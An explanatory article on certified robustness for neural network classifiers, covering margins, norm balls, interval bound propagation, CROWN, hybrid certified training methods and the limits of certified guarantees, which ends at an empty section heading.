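# Certified robustness as a training target: what the guarantee covers and whether it can extend to AI behaviour

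## What is a certified robustness bound?

Certified robustness is the area of machine learning concerned with proving that small changes to an input cannot change a neural network's answer. The network is usually an image classifier, which assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. A researcher chooses a picture, fixes how much an attacker may alter it, and tries to prove that no permitted alteration makes the network pick a wrong label. A certified robustness bound is the number such a proof produces. For a single picture, it is a lower limit on how far the right label outscores the others in the worst permitted case. For a whole test set, it is a lower limit on the share of pictures that the network labels correctly under every permitted alteration.

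Developers can use such bounds to check a finished network. Certified training uses them earlier, adjusting the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to improve the bound itself. Few safety properties allow this. Most scores that developers train on are stand-ins for what they want, so they are subject to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its target once someone optimises it. A proved bound might be an exception, at least for the narrow property it covers.

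### Scores, margins and norm balls

A classifier computes one score for each class, and its label is whichever class scores highest. Write s(x, j) for the score of class j on input x, and y for the correct class. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class:

m(x) = s(x, y) − max over j ≠ y of s(x, j)

If a network scores a picture of a cat 4.1 for "cat", 2.6 for "dog" and 0.3 for "truck", the margin is 1.5, the "cat" score minus the next highest. The network is right when the margin is positive and wrong when it is negative.

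An adversarial example is an input altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model gets it wrong. Two research groups independently described the effect in 2013, and it proved to be very general. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on one family of certified networks, lists perturbations too small to see on a display or hear through a loudspeaker that still change a classifier's label or displace the boxes an object detector draws. It also notes that these perturbations take little computation to find but rarely arise by chance. A network's success on a thousand test pictures with random noise added is therefore weak evidence that it would withstand a deliberate search.

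Any claim of robustness needs a threat model, the stated set of changes an attacker may make. Most of this literature assumes a "white-box" attacker, who knows the network's architecture and every weight but may move the input by at most a distance ε. The permitted inputs form a norm ball, the set of all inputs within ε of the original under a chosen measure of distance. The two most common measures are ℓ∞ and ℓ2. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single input value, so an ℓ∞ ball lets the attacker shift every value at once, each by up to ε. The ℓ2 distance is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squared changes, so an ℓ2 ball lets the attacker change a few values by a larger amount or many values by a smaller amount.

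ℓ∞ and ℓ2 balls allow different changes to an image. The pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, have 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. A common ℓ∞ limit is about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, roughly eight of the 256 brightness levels. An attacker who changes every value by the full 0.031 moves the image an ℓ2 distance of about 1.7. An ℓ2 ball of that radius would also let the attacker change a single value from 0 to 1, which the ℓ∞ ball forbids. A guarantee for one ball covers only the changes inside that ball, so it may not hold for the other.

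Local robustness at an input x is then the following property:

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε, m(x′) > 0

In words, the correct class keeps the highest score everywhere in the ball. No one could check this by testing every picture in the ball. Even counting only whole brightness levels, eight steps either way gives 17 choices for each of 3,072 values. That makes about 10^3780 pictures around one photograph.

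### Attacks and proofs approach the truth from opposite sides

What decides the matter is the smallest margin anywhere in the ball, and there are two ways to get at it. An attack searches the ball for a bad point. The standard one, projected gradient descent, repeatedly nudges the picture in the direction that raises the network's error and pulls it back whenever it leaves the ball. Wherever the search stops, some permitted input really has that margin, so the true minimum cannot be higher. A verifier, a program that tries to prove the property, reasons about the whole ball at once and produces a number L that the true minimum cannot fall below. Together:

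L ≤ smallest margin in the ball ≤ margin at the attacked input

If L is positive, the verifier has produced a certificate, a proof that the property holds for every input in the ball. If the attacked margin is negative, the attack has found an adversarial example. Often neither happens, and then we don't know whether the property holds throughout the ball.

Counting over a test set gives the ordering on which much of the subject depends:

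certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ adversarial accuracy

Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that a verifier proves will stay so throughout the ball. Adversarial accuracy is the share that the network still gets right after the strongest attack anyone tried. Take an invented case of 1,000 test pictures. The network gets 50 wrong with no interference, an attack breaks another 350, and a verifier certifies 400. Certified accuracy is 40%, adversarial accuracy is 60%, and the truth lies somewhere between, depending on the 200 pictures that neither program settled. (The ordering presumes the same pictures, the same ball and a verifier whose proofs are right.)

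A low certified score may only mean that the proof technique is too crude for the network, so it is not evidence that the network is fragile. Brau and colleagues stress that robustness and ease of certification are logically independent: a network can be hard to fool with no workable way to prove it, while a simple linear classifier is trivial to certify even if its margins are tiny. The first case is common in practice. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Li, Xie and Li (2020), reports that verifiers run on ordinarily trained networks tend either to take very long or to return bounds too loose to use. Certified training is appealing largely because it produces networks on which proofs succeed.

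Training reduces an error measure called the loss. Adversarial training and certified training both try to minimise the worst-case loss, which is the highest loss within the ball. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) explains that computing this value exactly is infeasible, so each method uses a substitute. Adversarial training uses the loss at the worst input an attack finds, which is never higher than the true worst case. Certified training uses a loss computed from the verifier's bound, which is never lower than the true worst case. Reducing the certified loss to some value therefore guarantees that the true worst-case loss on those training inputs is no higher than that value, whereas reducing the adversarial loss may leave the true worst case unchanged.

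### What a verifier can promise

A sound verifier never certifies a false property, which is why its certificates can be relied on. A complete verifier, given enough time, proves every true property of the kind it handles. When time is limited, one can use an incomplete verifier, which may return "unknown" for a network that is robust. Some methods also allow a small, pre-set chance that the certificate is wrong. Li, Xie and Li use 99.9% confidence as their example.

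Exact answers can take a lot of computation because of the units that make up the networks. Most verification work concerns ReLU networks, whose units compute max(0, z), which leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Once we know which units are passing their input through and which are outputting zero, the whole network is a linear function and standard methods settle the question quickly. But n units allow up to 2ⁿ combinations. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that deciding whether some permitted input drives a ReLU network to a forbidden output is NP-complete. The problem therefore belongs to a large family for which nobody knows an efficient general algorithm, so the difficulty is not just a weakness of checking combinations.

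Their proof translates logic puzzles into networks. The puzzle, 3-SAT, asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses, each of which needs at least one of three terms to be true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU handles a clause with terms q₁, q₂ and q₃:

1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

This equals 1 if any term is true and 0 if none is. The negation of a variable x is 1 − x. The outputs for all n clauses sum to n exactly when every clause holds. A further gadget handles inputs between 0 and 1. A program that could always determine quickly whether the network's output can reach n would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

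This is a statement about the worst case, and Katz and colleagues were still able to verify useful properties in practice. Their verifier, which is sound and complete, branches on a unit only when it has to. They ran it on 45 prototype networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, each with 300 ReLUs, and proved properties such as that a network always reports "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. Naive enumeration could have required checking up to 2³⁰⁰ cases. Small random changes to a network's weights do not remove the worst-case difficulty in general. In *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, Soltanalian (2026) shows that, under a standard complexity assumption, no sound and complete verifier runs in polynomial expected time on every network after such changes. The theorem leaves open whether typical trained networks are hard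 to verify.

In October 2026 OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT takes exponential time. This removed one argument that exponential time is unavoidable, but P versus NP, the question of whether NP-complete problems have efficient algorithms, remains open, as Lance Fortnow points out in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026). Some finer results about verification relied on the hypothesis. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025), for instance, used it to argue that known algorithms for a related ReLU problem were close to the best possible. That argument no longer holds, but its conclusion may still be true, as Fortnow notes of such results generally in an earlier post, Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The refutation does not make verifiers faster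 in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the new algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on any input that fits in a computer's memory.

Most practical verifiers for larger networks therefore compute a value that is guaranteed not to exceed the true minimum margin but may be far below it. Interval bound propagation, which passes a lower and an upper limit for each value through every layer, is among the methods that need the least computation. Li, Xie and Li describe a trade-off between scalability and tightness, in which methods that come close to the true minimum do not scale to large networks, and those that do scale give loose bounds.

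### Defences that only attacks had tested

Because proofs are so hard to compute, researchers often attack a network as hard as possible instead and report its accuracy under attack. The field did this for years, and the results were often misleading. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading conference. All nine claimed white-box robustness without a proof, and seven relied, deliberately or by accident, on obfuscated gradients. Standard attacks follow the gradient, the local slope that shows how to change the input to cause an error. A defence can block these attacks by inserting a step with no usable gradient, randomising the input, or chaining so many computations that the gradient vanishes or explodes. The network then scores higher even though the adversarial examples still exist.

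Athalye and colleagues repaired the attacks with fairly simple changes. Where a defence had a step without a slope, they ran the real network forwards and substituted a smooth approximation only when computing the slope. Where it used randomness, they averaged over many random draws. They kept to the threat model specified for each defence, and still broke six of the seven completely and the last one partially. Four fell to 0% accuracy when tested without added adversarial training. The plain adversarial training method in the sample kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the ℓ∞ limit of 0.031.

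Many researchers then tried to test their defences against adaptive attacks, which are designed to defeat a particular defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen more published defences whose inventors had attempted such tests. They concluded that this testing can't be automated, because no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen. As Athalye and colleagues point out, one successful attack is enough to break a defence, so defending requires showing that no attack can succeed.

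*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) points out that an attack-based score is a tractable surrogate for the true worst-case risk, and that training may end up optimising the surrogate instead. An attack can fail because the ball contains no adversarial example or because the attack cannot find the ones it contains, and both failures improve the score equally. Using search methods that need no gradients, Uesato and colleagues drove the accuracy of several then-recent defences to near zero. Optimising the surrogate in place of the true risk is a fairly clear case of Goodhart's law. It can happen through the training algorithm and also through researchers, who keep the designs that score well and drop the rest.

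A provable score looked attractive because a stronger attack can't overturn it. If a sound verifier certifies 60% of a test set, no attack within the same perturbation ball can bring robust accuracy on those images below 60%. Making a network harder to verify only loosens the bound and lowers the score. So, provided the proof is correct, training can't inflate a certified score in the way it can inflate an attack-based one.

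### From the score to a conclusion about the world

That proviso is one of four needed to infer from a high certified score that a classifier will behave as its developers want. The mathematics must be valid, meaning that the computed quantity is a lower bound on the margin for the kind of network in question. The software and hardware must also implement the mathematics faithfully. Soundness proofs usually treat network values as exact real numbers, but computers round. Reluplex, an early example, has a soundness proof in real arithmetic and an implementation in floating point. A bug in the verifier, or a deployed network that rounds differently from the verified one, can invalidate the guarantee even if the theorem is correct.

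The specification, the formal statement of what is to be proved, also has to match what we want. A norm ball may leave out changes that matter, or include a change that should alter the answer. A certificate doesn't show that the answer is right either. Brau and colleagues point out that if a model is confidently wrong about an input, its certificate guarantees only that it stays wrong on nearby inputs. Certified accuracy excludes such cases on a test set, where inputs are labelled, but in use there are no labels, so a certificate shows only that the answer is stable.

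The last condition is that the test inputs are representative of future inputs. Each certificate covers the ball around one test picture, and a new picture almost always falls outside all of these balls. Certified accuracy is therefore proved only for the test set, and for other pictures it is a statistical estimate. With 10,000 test pictures drawn at random from the same source as future inputs, the sampling error is about plus or minus one percentage point. That margin doesn't apply if future inputs come from a different source.

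## How does a provable bound become a training loss?

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to lower its average loss on the training examples. Robust training lowers the average worst-case loss instead. With θ for the weights and B(x) for the ball around x, the objective is:

minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ max over x′ in B(x) of loss(x′, y; θ) ]

Madry and colleagues introduced this min-max objective in 2018, according to Kaulen and colleagues. Adversarial training replaces the inner maximum with an underestimate, and certified training with an overestimate.

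An underestimate can leave a flaw in place because the attack never finds it. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, give an example from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They attacked one picture of an eight with 200 steps of projected gradient descent and ten random restarts, and the network still labelled it an eight. An exact solver then found a permitted picture that the network labelled a two. Over much of the ball, the gradient did not point toward the corner where the misclassified inputs lay, so training on that attack would not have corrected them.

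An overestimate avoids this problem, but a developer can train on it only if it takes little computation and changes gradually with the weights. Gowal and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 for 100,000 steps with 1,600 pictures per step, which required 160 million bounds. Complete verifiers are far too slow for that, and a result of only "proved" or "not proved" provides no useful gradient for adjusting the weights. Interval bound propagation (IBP) meets both requirements.

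### Passing a box through the network

A very small network is enough to show the method. It has two inputs and two hidden units:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)  and  h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

Let h₁ be the score of the correct class and h₂ the score of the only other class, so the margin is h₁ − h₂. On the input (0.6, 0.4), the scores are 1.0 and 0.2, so the margin is 0.8. The attacker may change each coordinate by up to ε = 0.1.

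An ℓ∞ ball is a box, with one interval for each input value. IBP describes the box by its centre μ and its radius r, here (0.6, 0.4) and (0.1, 0.1). An affine layer, which multiplies its input by a weight matrix W and adds a constant b, turns this into a new box:

new centre = Wμ + b  
new radius = |W|r

|W| is the weight matrix with all minus signs removed. An attacker who wants to raise a unit's value moves each input up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, so every input adds the size of its weight times its radius. In the example, x₁ + x₂ has centre 1.0 and radius 0.2, and x₁ − x₂ has centre 0.2 and radius 0.2. The two intervals are therefore [0.8, 1.2] and [0, 0.4].

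The rule for a ReLU applies it to both ends of the interval. This works because a ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so the ends of the input interval give the lowest and highest outputs. Both intervals here are already at or above zero, so the ReLU leaves them unchanged. In a deeper network, the same two rules apply layer after layer.

In the worst case the intervals allow, the correct class gets its lower limit and the other class gets its upper limit. The margin is then 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, which is positive, so IBP proves that the label cannot change. The true minimum margin is 0.6, because both units pass their input through everywhere in this ball, which makes the margin (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, and x₂ is at least 0.3.

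Now let ε = 0.2. The interval for h₁ becomes [0.6, 1.4]. The input to the second unit ranges from −0.2 to 0.6, so h₂ lies in [0, 0.6]. The IBP bound is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, which is too low to certify robustness, although the true minimum is 0.4 and the network is robust.

IBP loses precision here because h₁ and h₂ both depend on x₁. For h₁ to be as low as 0.6, x₁ must be 0.4, and for h₂ to be as high as 0.6, x₁ must be 0.8. No single input does both, but IBP stores only a separate range for each unit, so it treats h₁ and h₂ as if they varied independently. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) notes that the excess width grows as these intervals pass through further layers.

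Gowal and colleagues remove one source of this error at the final layer. This layer is usually affine, so they subtract one class's weights from the other's before computing the bound. If both scores include the same hidden unit with the same weight, its contribution cancels. Bounding the scores separately would count that unit's uncertainty twice.

### From a margin to a loss

Certified accuracy makes a poor training loss because it is a count. It changes only when some picture's bound crosses zero, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Certified training normally uses the cross-entropy loss, the standard loss for classifiers, which can be written in terms of margins. If m_j is the correct class's score minus the score of class j, then:

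loss = ln(1 + Σ exp(−m_j)), summing over all j ≠ y

The loss falls whenever any margin rises. The developer gets the certified loss by replacing each margin m_j with its proved lower bound L_j. In the example with ε = 0.2, the loss on the unaltered input is 0.37, the true worst-case loss is 0.51 and the certified loss is 0.69.

This number is computed from the weights using only multiplication, addition, absolute values, ReLUs and a smooth final function. Each has a slope almost everywhere, so the software that computes gradients in ordinary training can also compute how each weight affects the bound. Let w be the weight on x₁ in the second unit, currently 1. At ε = 0.2, the upper limit on h₂ is 0.8w − 0.2. Lowering w by 0.1 raises the bound on the margin by 0.08, so gradient descent will lower w.

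As w falls, the bound improves faster than the true minimum. At w = 0.5, the IBP bound has risen from 0 to 0.4 and the true minimum from 0.4 to 0.6. At w = 0.25, the second unit outputs zero for every permitted input, and the bound and the true minimum are both 0.6. So training has made the network more robust and made IBP exact on it.

The bounds add little computation, about as much as two forward passes (ordinary evaluations of the network), according to Gowal and colleagues. Each pass through the training data took their small MNIST network 1.5 seconds with standard training, 3.5 seconds with IBP and 8.5 seconds with adversarial training, which needs several attack steps per picture.

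### Why training tightens the bound

In *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) worked out when IBP is exact for linear networks, which have several layers but no ReLUs. In a two-layer linear network, an input reaches an output along one path through each hidden unit, and each path contributes the product of its two weights. IBP is exact if and only if, for every pair of input and output, no two of these products have opposite signs. In the toy network, x₁ reaches the margin along paths with products +1 and −1, which cancel, but IBP adds their absolute values. The paths from x₂ both have product +1, so IBP loses no precision there.

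Exactness severely restricts the network's weights. Mao and colleagues show that if the combined weight matrix is d × d and has no zero entries, only 2d − 1 of its d² signs can be chosen freely. For d = 10, that is 19 out of 100. A network under this restriction can represent fewer functions, which helps explain why certified training reduces accuracy on unaltered pictures.

They measure the precision of IBP by its tightness, the width of the smallest box containing all reachable outputs divided by the width of the IBP box. A tightness of 1 means the bound is exact, and the toy network at ε = 0.1 has a tightness of 0.5. They prove that, under some technical conditions, gradient steps on the part of the IBP loss due to the perturbation do not reduce tightness in linear networks. In a four-layer CIFAR-10 network with ε = 2/255, they measured a tightness of 0.001 after adversarial training and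 0.803 after IBP training.

Gowal and colleagues checked the effect by comparing IBP with a much more exact verifier. On their IBP-trained MNIST network at ε = 0.3, IBP could not certify 8.21% of the test images, and the stronger verifier could not certify 8.05%. The gap was larger on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, where the figures were 55.88% and 49.98%. So IBP can be fairly precise on networks trained with it, even though it is very imprecise on most others.

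### Raising ε gradually

IBP has none of this precision at the start of training. Random initial weights have mixed signs, and IBP doesn't account for nearly all the cancellation that keeps real outputs small. For a two-layer linear network with 500 hidden units, Mao and colleagues calculate an expected tightness of about 0.056, which makes the IBP box about 18 times too wide. The error grows by at least the same factor with each further pair of layers of that width, so with six layers the box is more than 5,000 times too wide. A loss computed from such a box is enormous and gives little indication of which weights to change.

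Gowal and colleagues therefore begin with ε = 0, where the box is a single point and the certified loss equals the ordinary loss, and raise ε slowly to its target. They also combine the two losses:

total loss = κ × clean loss + (1 − κ) × certified loss

The clean loss is the loss on the unaltered picture. The weight κ starts at 1 and falls steadily, and a final value of 1/2 worked well on all the datasets tested. In the CIFAR-10 runs, the network trained on clean pictures for the first 5,000 steps. Over the next 50,000, ε rose and κ fell, and both stayed at their final values for the remaining 45,000. The final training ε was 10% larger than the test ε, because training with a larger ε made robustness carry over better to new pictures.

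Without the gradual increase in ε, every network they trained on MNIST with ε = 0.4 failed. The best reached 11.35% accuracy, the same as answering "one" to every picture. Later work shortened the increase with better starting weights and an added penalty, but *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025), a benchmark of certified training methods, still raises ε from zero for every method.

Including the clean loss weakens the guarantee slightly, because the total can be lower than the true worst-case loss and so is no longer an upper bound on it. But the clean loss is never negative, so with κ = 1/2 the certified loss is at most twice the total.

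### Enclosing each ReLU between two lines

IBP discards each unit's dependence on x₁ because it replaces the unit with a range of numbers. A linear relaxation keeps the dependence on the input by replacing each ReLU with two straight lines, one never above it and one never below it. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) call their version CROWN in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*.

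Suppose the input z to a ReLU lies between l and u. If both are positive the ReLU is just the line z, and if both are negative it is the line 0, so there is nothing to approximate. The difficult case is an unstable unit, where l is negative and u is positive. On a graph the ReLU is then flat up to zero and rises at 45 degrees afterwards. The upper line joins the two ends of this bent curve:

upper line = u(z − l) / (u − l)

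The lower line passes through the bend and can have any slope from 0 to 1. CROWN uses slope 1 if u is at least |l| and slope 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the lower line and the curve.

CROWN then works backwards from the margin. Wherever a ReLU appears with a positive coefficient it substitutes the lower line, and wherever the coefficient is negative it substitutes the upper line, until only a linear function of the input is left. In the toy network at ε = 0.2, the first unit is always active, so h₁ = x₁ + x₂. The second has l = −0.2 and u = 0.6, so h₂ is at most 0.75(x₁ − x₂) + 0.15. Therefore:

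margin ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − 0.75(x₁ − x₂) − 0.15 = 0.25x₁ + 1.75x₂ − 0.15

Most of the x₁ term has cancelled. The bound is lowest in the box at x₁ = 0.4 and x₂ = 0.2, where it equals 0.3. The true minimum is 0.4 and IBP gave 0, so using the lines recovers most of the margin that IBP lost and certifies the input.

However, CROWN requires a lot of computation, because it works backwards from every hidden unit in turn to find that unit's l and u. With m layers of n units, this takes on the order of m²n³ operations, against mn² for an ordinary forward pass. For seven layers of 1,000 units, it would be roughly 7,000 times slower than a forward pass. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, trained networks on a closely related relaxation. Training a small MNIST network took about five hours on one graphics processor, 100 to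 1,000 times longer than ordinary training.

CROWN-IBP, a compromise introduced by Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, uses IBP to find l and u for the hidden units and works backwards with lines only once, from the final margins. The extra computation is then roughly proportional to the number of classes, which is ten for CIFAR-10. They train on a weighted average of the CROWN-IBP and IBP bounds, which is a valid lower bound because both of those are. In most of their runs, all the weight starts on CROWN-IBP and moves to IBP as ε grows. Starting with CROWN-IBP steadies early training, when plain intervals are at their worst. Tighter relaxations often train worse networks, however, and *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still places IBP at the core of all recent state-of-the-art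 methods.

Training also fits a network to the particular bound in the loss. Zhang and colleagues verified a small IBP-trained MNIST network at ε = 0.3 with both IBP and CROWN. IBP failed to certify 10.68% of the test images, while CROWN, usually the tighter method, failed on 65.26%. CROWN can do worse because neither method is always tighter. For an unstable unit with l = −0.2 and u = 0.6, CROWN's lower line goes down to −0.2, whereas IBP correctly keeps the output at zero or above. A poor result from one verifier may therefore only mean that the developer trained the network for another.

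### What a low certified loss guarantees

Take one training example and any permitted input x′. Each true margin m_j at x′ is at least L_j, because that is what the verifier proved. The loss falls as margins rise, so the loss at x′ is no higher than the loss computed from the L_j. This holds for every x′ in the ball, including the worst one:

max over x′ in B(x) of loss(x′, y) ≤ certified loss

If an example's certified loss is below ln 2 (about 0.69), every L_j is positive and the example has a certificate. Any example without a certificate therefore has a loss of at least 0.69, so if the certified loss averages 0.1 over the training set, at most about 14% of the examples can lack one.

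The guarantee is that the true worst-case loss is no higher than the certified loss. Zhang and colleagues overstate this when they write that minimising the upper bound guarantees that the true worst-case loss is also minimised. The certified loss could fall from 2.0 to 1.0 while the true worst-case loss rose from 0.5 to 0.8, because 0.8 is still below the bound. But if the certified loss reaches 0.2, no undiscovered attack covered by the bound can raise the loss to 0.8.

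The inequality also applies to one example at a time. Training chooses weights that give good bounds on the training pictures, but this does not imply good bounds on other pictures. Wong and Kolter state that their robustness guarantee concerns the training data and that they do not address generalisation. When Mao, Balauca and Vechev trained networks with published settings, the networks often overfitted strongly, doing much better on training pictures than on unseen ones. The researchers strengthened a penalty on large weights until performance on the two sets roughly matched.

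Once the weights are fixed, a developer can still run the verifier on any new picture. Training doesn't guarantee that the verifier will succeed, but any certificate it produces is as valid as one for a training picture. Wong and Kolter use this to screen inputs without knowing their labels. Their system computes the bound for whichever class the network predicts and flags the input if the proof fails. Suppose an attacker takes a picture that the network labels correctly and changes it by at most ε to get a wrong label. The original picture is within ε of the altered one, and the network gives it a different label, so no sound verifier can certify the altered picture, and the system flags it. The system also flags some harmless pictures, and more of them when the bound is loose.

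## What do the best methods optimise, and how much robustness results?

Training with a tighter relaxation usually produces a less robust network, even though the tighter relaxation gives a bound closer to the true worst case. Researchers call this the paradox of certified training, and it is the main reason leading methods still compute their bounds with IBP, the loosest of the common relaxations. But their loss now mixes IBP with adversarial attacks and is no longer a bound on the worst case, so a separate verifier has to prove robustness after training.

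### Tighter bounds, worse networks

In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) compared five relaxations. They ranked them by tightness on one ordinarily trained MNIST network, recording the share of images each relaxation could certify as ε grew and measuring the area under that curve. They then trained a small convolutional network with each relaxation and used the same relaxation to certify it at ε = 0.3.

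| Relaxation | Tightness | Certified accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

(hBox uses intervals for unstable units and exact linear relations for the rest. DeepZ encloses each unstable ReLU between two parallel lines. The CROWN-IBP in this comparison stays with the line-based bound throughout training instead of moving to IBP.)

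The pattern holds for more than one network. IBP gave the highest certified accuracy in five of six combinations of dataset and architecture, and came 0.7 points behind CROWN-IBP in the sixth.

Training with hBox certified 83.7% of images and training with IBP certified 86.8%, even though hBox is provably the tighter relaxation on every network. With the same weights, hBox certifies at least as many images as IBP, so its best possible result is at least as good as IBP's. Weights that would let hBox match IBP's 86.8% therefore exist, but gradient descent on the hBox loss didn't find them.

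Jovanović and colleagues attribute this to two properties of the loss. One is discontinuity. For example, a network might have one input x between −1 and 1, one adjustable weight w, and the output ReLU(x + w) + 1. For any w between −1 and 1, the lowest possible output is 1, because x = −1 switches the unit off. IBP gives exactly this value. CROWN chooses its lower line by comparing the two ends of the unit's range, w − 1 and w + 1. As w rises from slightly below zero to slightly above it, CROWN switches from a flat line to a sloping one, and the bound falls from 1 to about 0, although the network has hardly changed. The bound is constant just before the drop, so its gradient does not reveal the drop. In a large network, a jump like this can occur at every unit whose range becomes centred on zero.

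The other property is sensitivity, which measures how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. If the first-layer weights all shift by δ along the gradient, each IBP bound changes as a piecewise-linear function of δ. CROWN and DeepZ use an upper line with slope u/(u − l), whose numerator and denominator both depend on the weights, and later layers combine these slopes into ratios of high-degree polynomials. For a network with four affine layers of 100 units each, the formula in the paper allows a degree of up to 18 million. Real networks may be far below this worst-case limit, but such functions can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

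The best evidence for the first explanation comes from an experiment in which the researchers deliberately made IBP worse by widening every interval before each ReLU. They widened the intervals either by a constant amount or by an amount that jumped as the interval's ends moved, and they controlled how often it jumped. At one level of widening, the constant version certified 80.0% of MNIST images. A slightly tighter version with few jumps certified 81.8%, so tightness helps when jumps are rare. A version with comparable tightness but a thousand times as many jumps certified only 57.0%, with large differences between runs.

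The evidence on sensitivity is less direct. DeepZ is the only one of the five relaxations that is both continuous and highly sensitive, but it also differs from IBP in other ways. Jovanović and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say exactly how much each property matters. None of their attempts to repair the tighter relaxations beat IBP, and removing one defect usually introduced another. For example, holding CROWN's lower line fixed removed the jump at balanced units but created a new one elsewhere.

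IBP also has a drawback, because its tightness comes from restricting the network's weights. In the CTBENCH benchmark, Mao and colleagues compared this tightness with certified accuracy across several training methods. At small ε, the networks with the highest certified accuracy were consistently those on which IBP was least tight, and for the best of them its tightness was close to zero. At large ε the relation was much less clear, and networks with similar tightness could differ a lot in certified accuracy. Relaxing the restriction therefore helps at small ε, provided that another verifier can handle the resulting network.

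### Losses that are no longer bounds

Better verifiers made this possible. The leading ones use branch-and-bound, which splits a hard problem into cases and bounds each separately. The toy network from the previous section shows why this helps. At ε = 0.2, IBP gave a lower bound of 0 on its margin and CROWN gave 0.3, while the true minimum was 0.4. Only the second hidden unit was unstable. If it passes its input through, the margin is 2x₂, which is at least 0.4. If it outputs zero, the margin is x₁ + x₂, which is at least 0.6. One of the two cases must hold, so the margin is at least 0.4, which matches the true minimum. Each further split can double the number of cases, so the method is far too slow for a training loop, but it is feasible on a finished network.

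*On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (De Palma, Durand and colleagues, 2024) describes how these verifiers led researchers to hybrid training methods. A network now had to be simple enough only for branch-and-bound to verify, not for IBP to certify. Relying less on IBP during training could achieve this with less damage to clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images that the network labels correctly. Three hybrids recur in the comparisons below.

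SABR runs an attack to find a bad point in the ball, then applies IBP to a small box around that point. In the toy network at ε = 0.2, suppose the attack finds (0.6, 0.2), where the margin is 0.4. A box with a quarter of the ball's radius, moved just far enough to fit inside the ball, is centred at (0.6, 0.25). IBP gives a lower bound of 0.3 on the margin in that box, much closer to the true minimum over the ball than the 0 it gives for the whole ball. But the bound holds only for the small box. If the attack had failed to move from the original input, the same calculation would have given 0.6, which is higher than the true minimum.

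TAPS divides the network in two. IBP computes a box of possible values at an intermediate layer, and an attack then searches that box for the values that lead to the worst output from the remaining layers. IBP overestimates the worst case, the attack underestimates it, and the two errors partly cancel. STAPS combines TAPS with SABR's small box.

MTL-IBP is the simplest of the three, since it takes a weighted average of the two losses:

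loss = (1 − τ) × loss at the attacked input + τ × IBP loss

With τ = 0 this is adversarial training, and with τ = 1 it is pure IBP. For values in between, the result may lie above or below the true worst-case loss, depending on how well the attack did and how loose the interval bound is. CTBENCH's version for CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255 lets the attack search a larger ball than the one to be certified, so even the first term may exceed the true worst-case loss.

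The share given to the provable part can be tiny. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, used τ = 0.004 for MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, and τ = 0.5 at 8/255. For SABR, the small box had 1% of the full radius at 2/255 and 70% at 8/255. A low MTL-IBP loss still limits the worst-case loss, because the attack term is never negative and so the IBP loss is at most the total divided by τ. The earlier IBP recipe weighted clean and certified loss equally, so its certified loss was at most 2 times the total. With τ = 0.004 the factor is 250, and the total would have to fall below 0.003 to imply that an example had a certificate, so nobody relies on the training loss for that.

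The certificates come from a separate, sound verifier, so a poor training loss can lower the certified score but can't create false certificates. However, the hybrids give up the guarantee during training that a low loss means a low worst-case loss. Gradient descent now reduces a different quantity from the one researchers report, and the link between the two rests more on empirical results than on proof.

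Results collected by Kaulen and colleagues show how much certified accuracy depends on the verifier. For one MTL-IBP configuration on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, CROWN alone certified 51.35% of test images and a complete verifier certified 63.24%. At 8/255, where the hybrids rely much more on IBP, CROWN certified 34.64% and the complete verifier 35.44%.

The certified score still influences these networks, because developers use it to choose the settings. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* gives an example from Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. As the weight on the IBP term of a hybrid loss fell from 0.05 to 0.0005, accuracy on clean and attacked images rose. Certified accuracy also rose at first, but then dropped steeply. Developers therefore have to find the best weight for certification by training many networks and verifying each one.

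### How much certified training achieves

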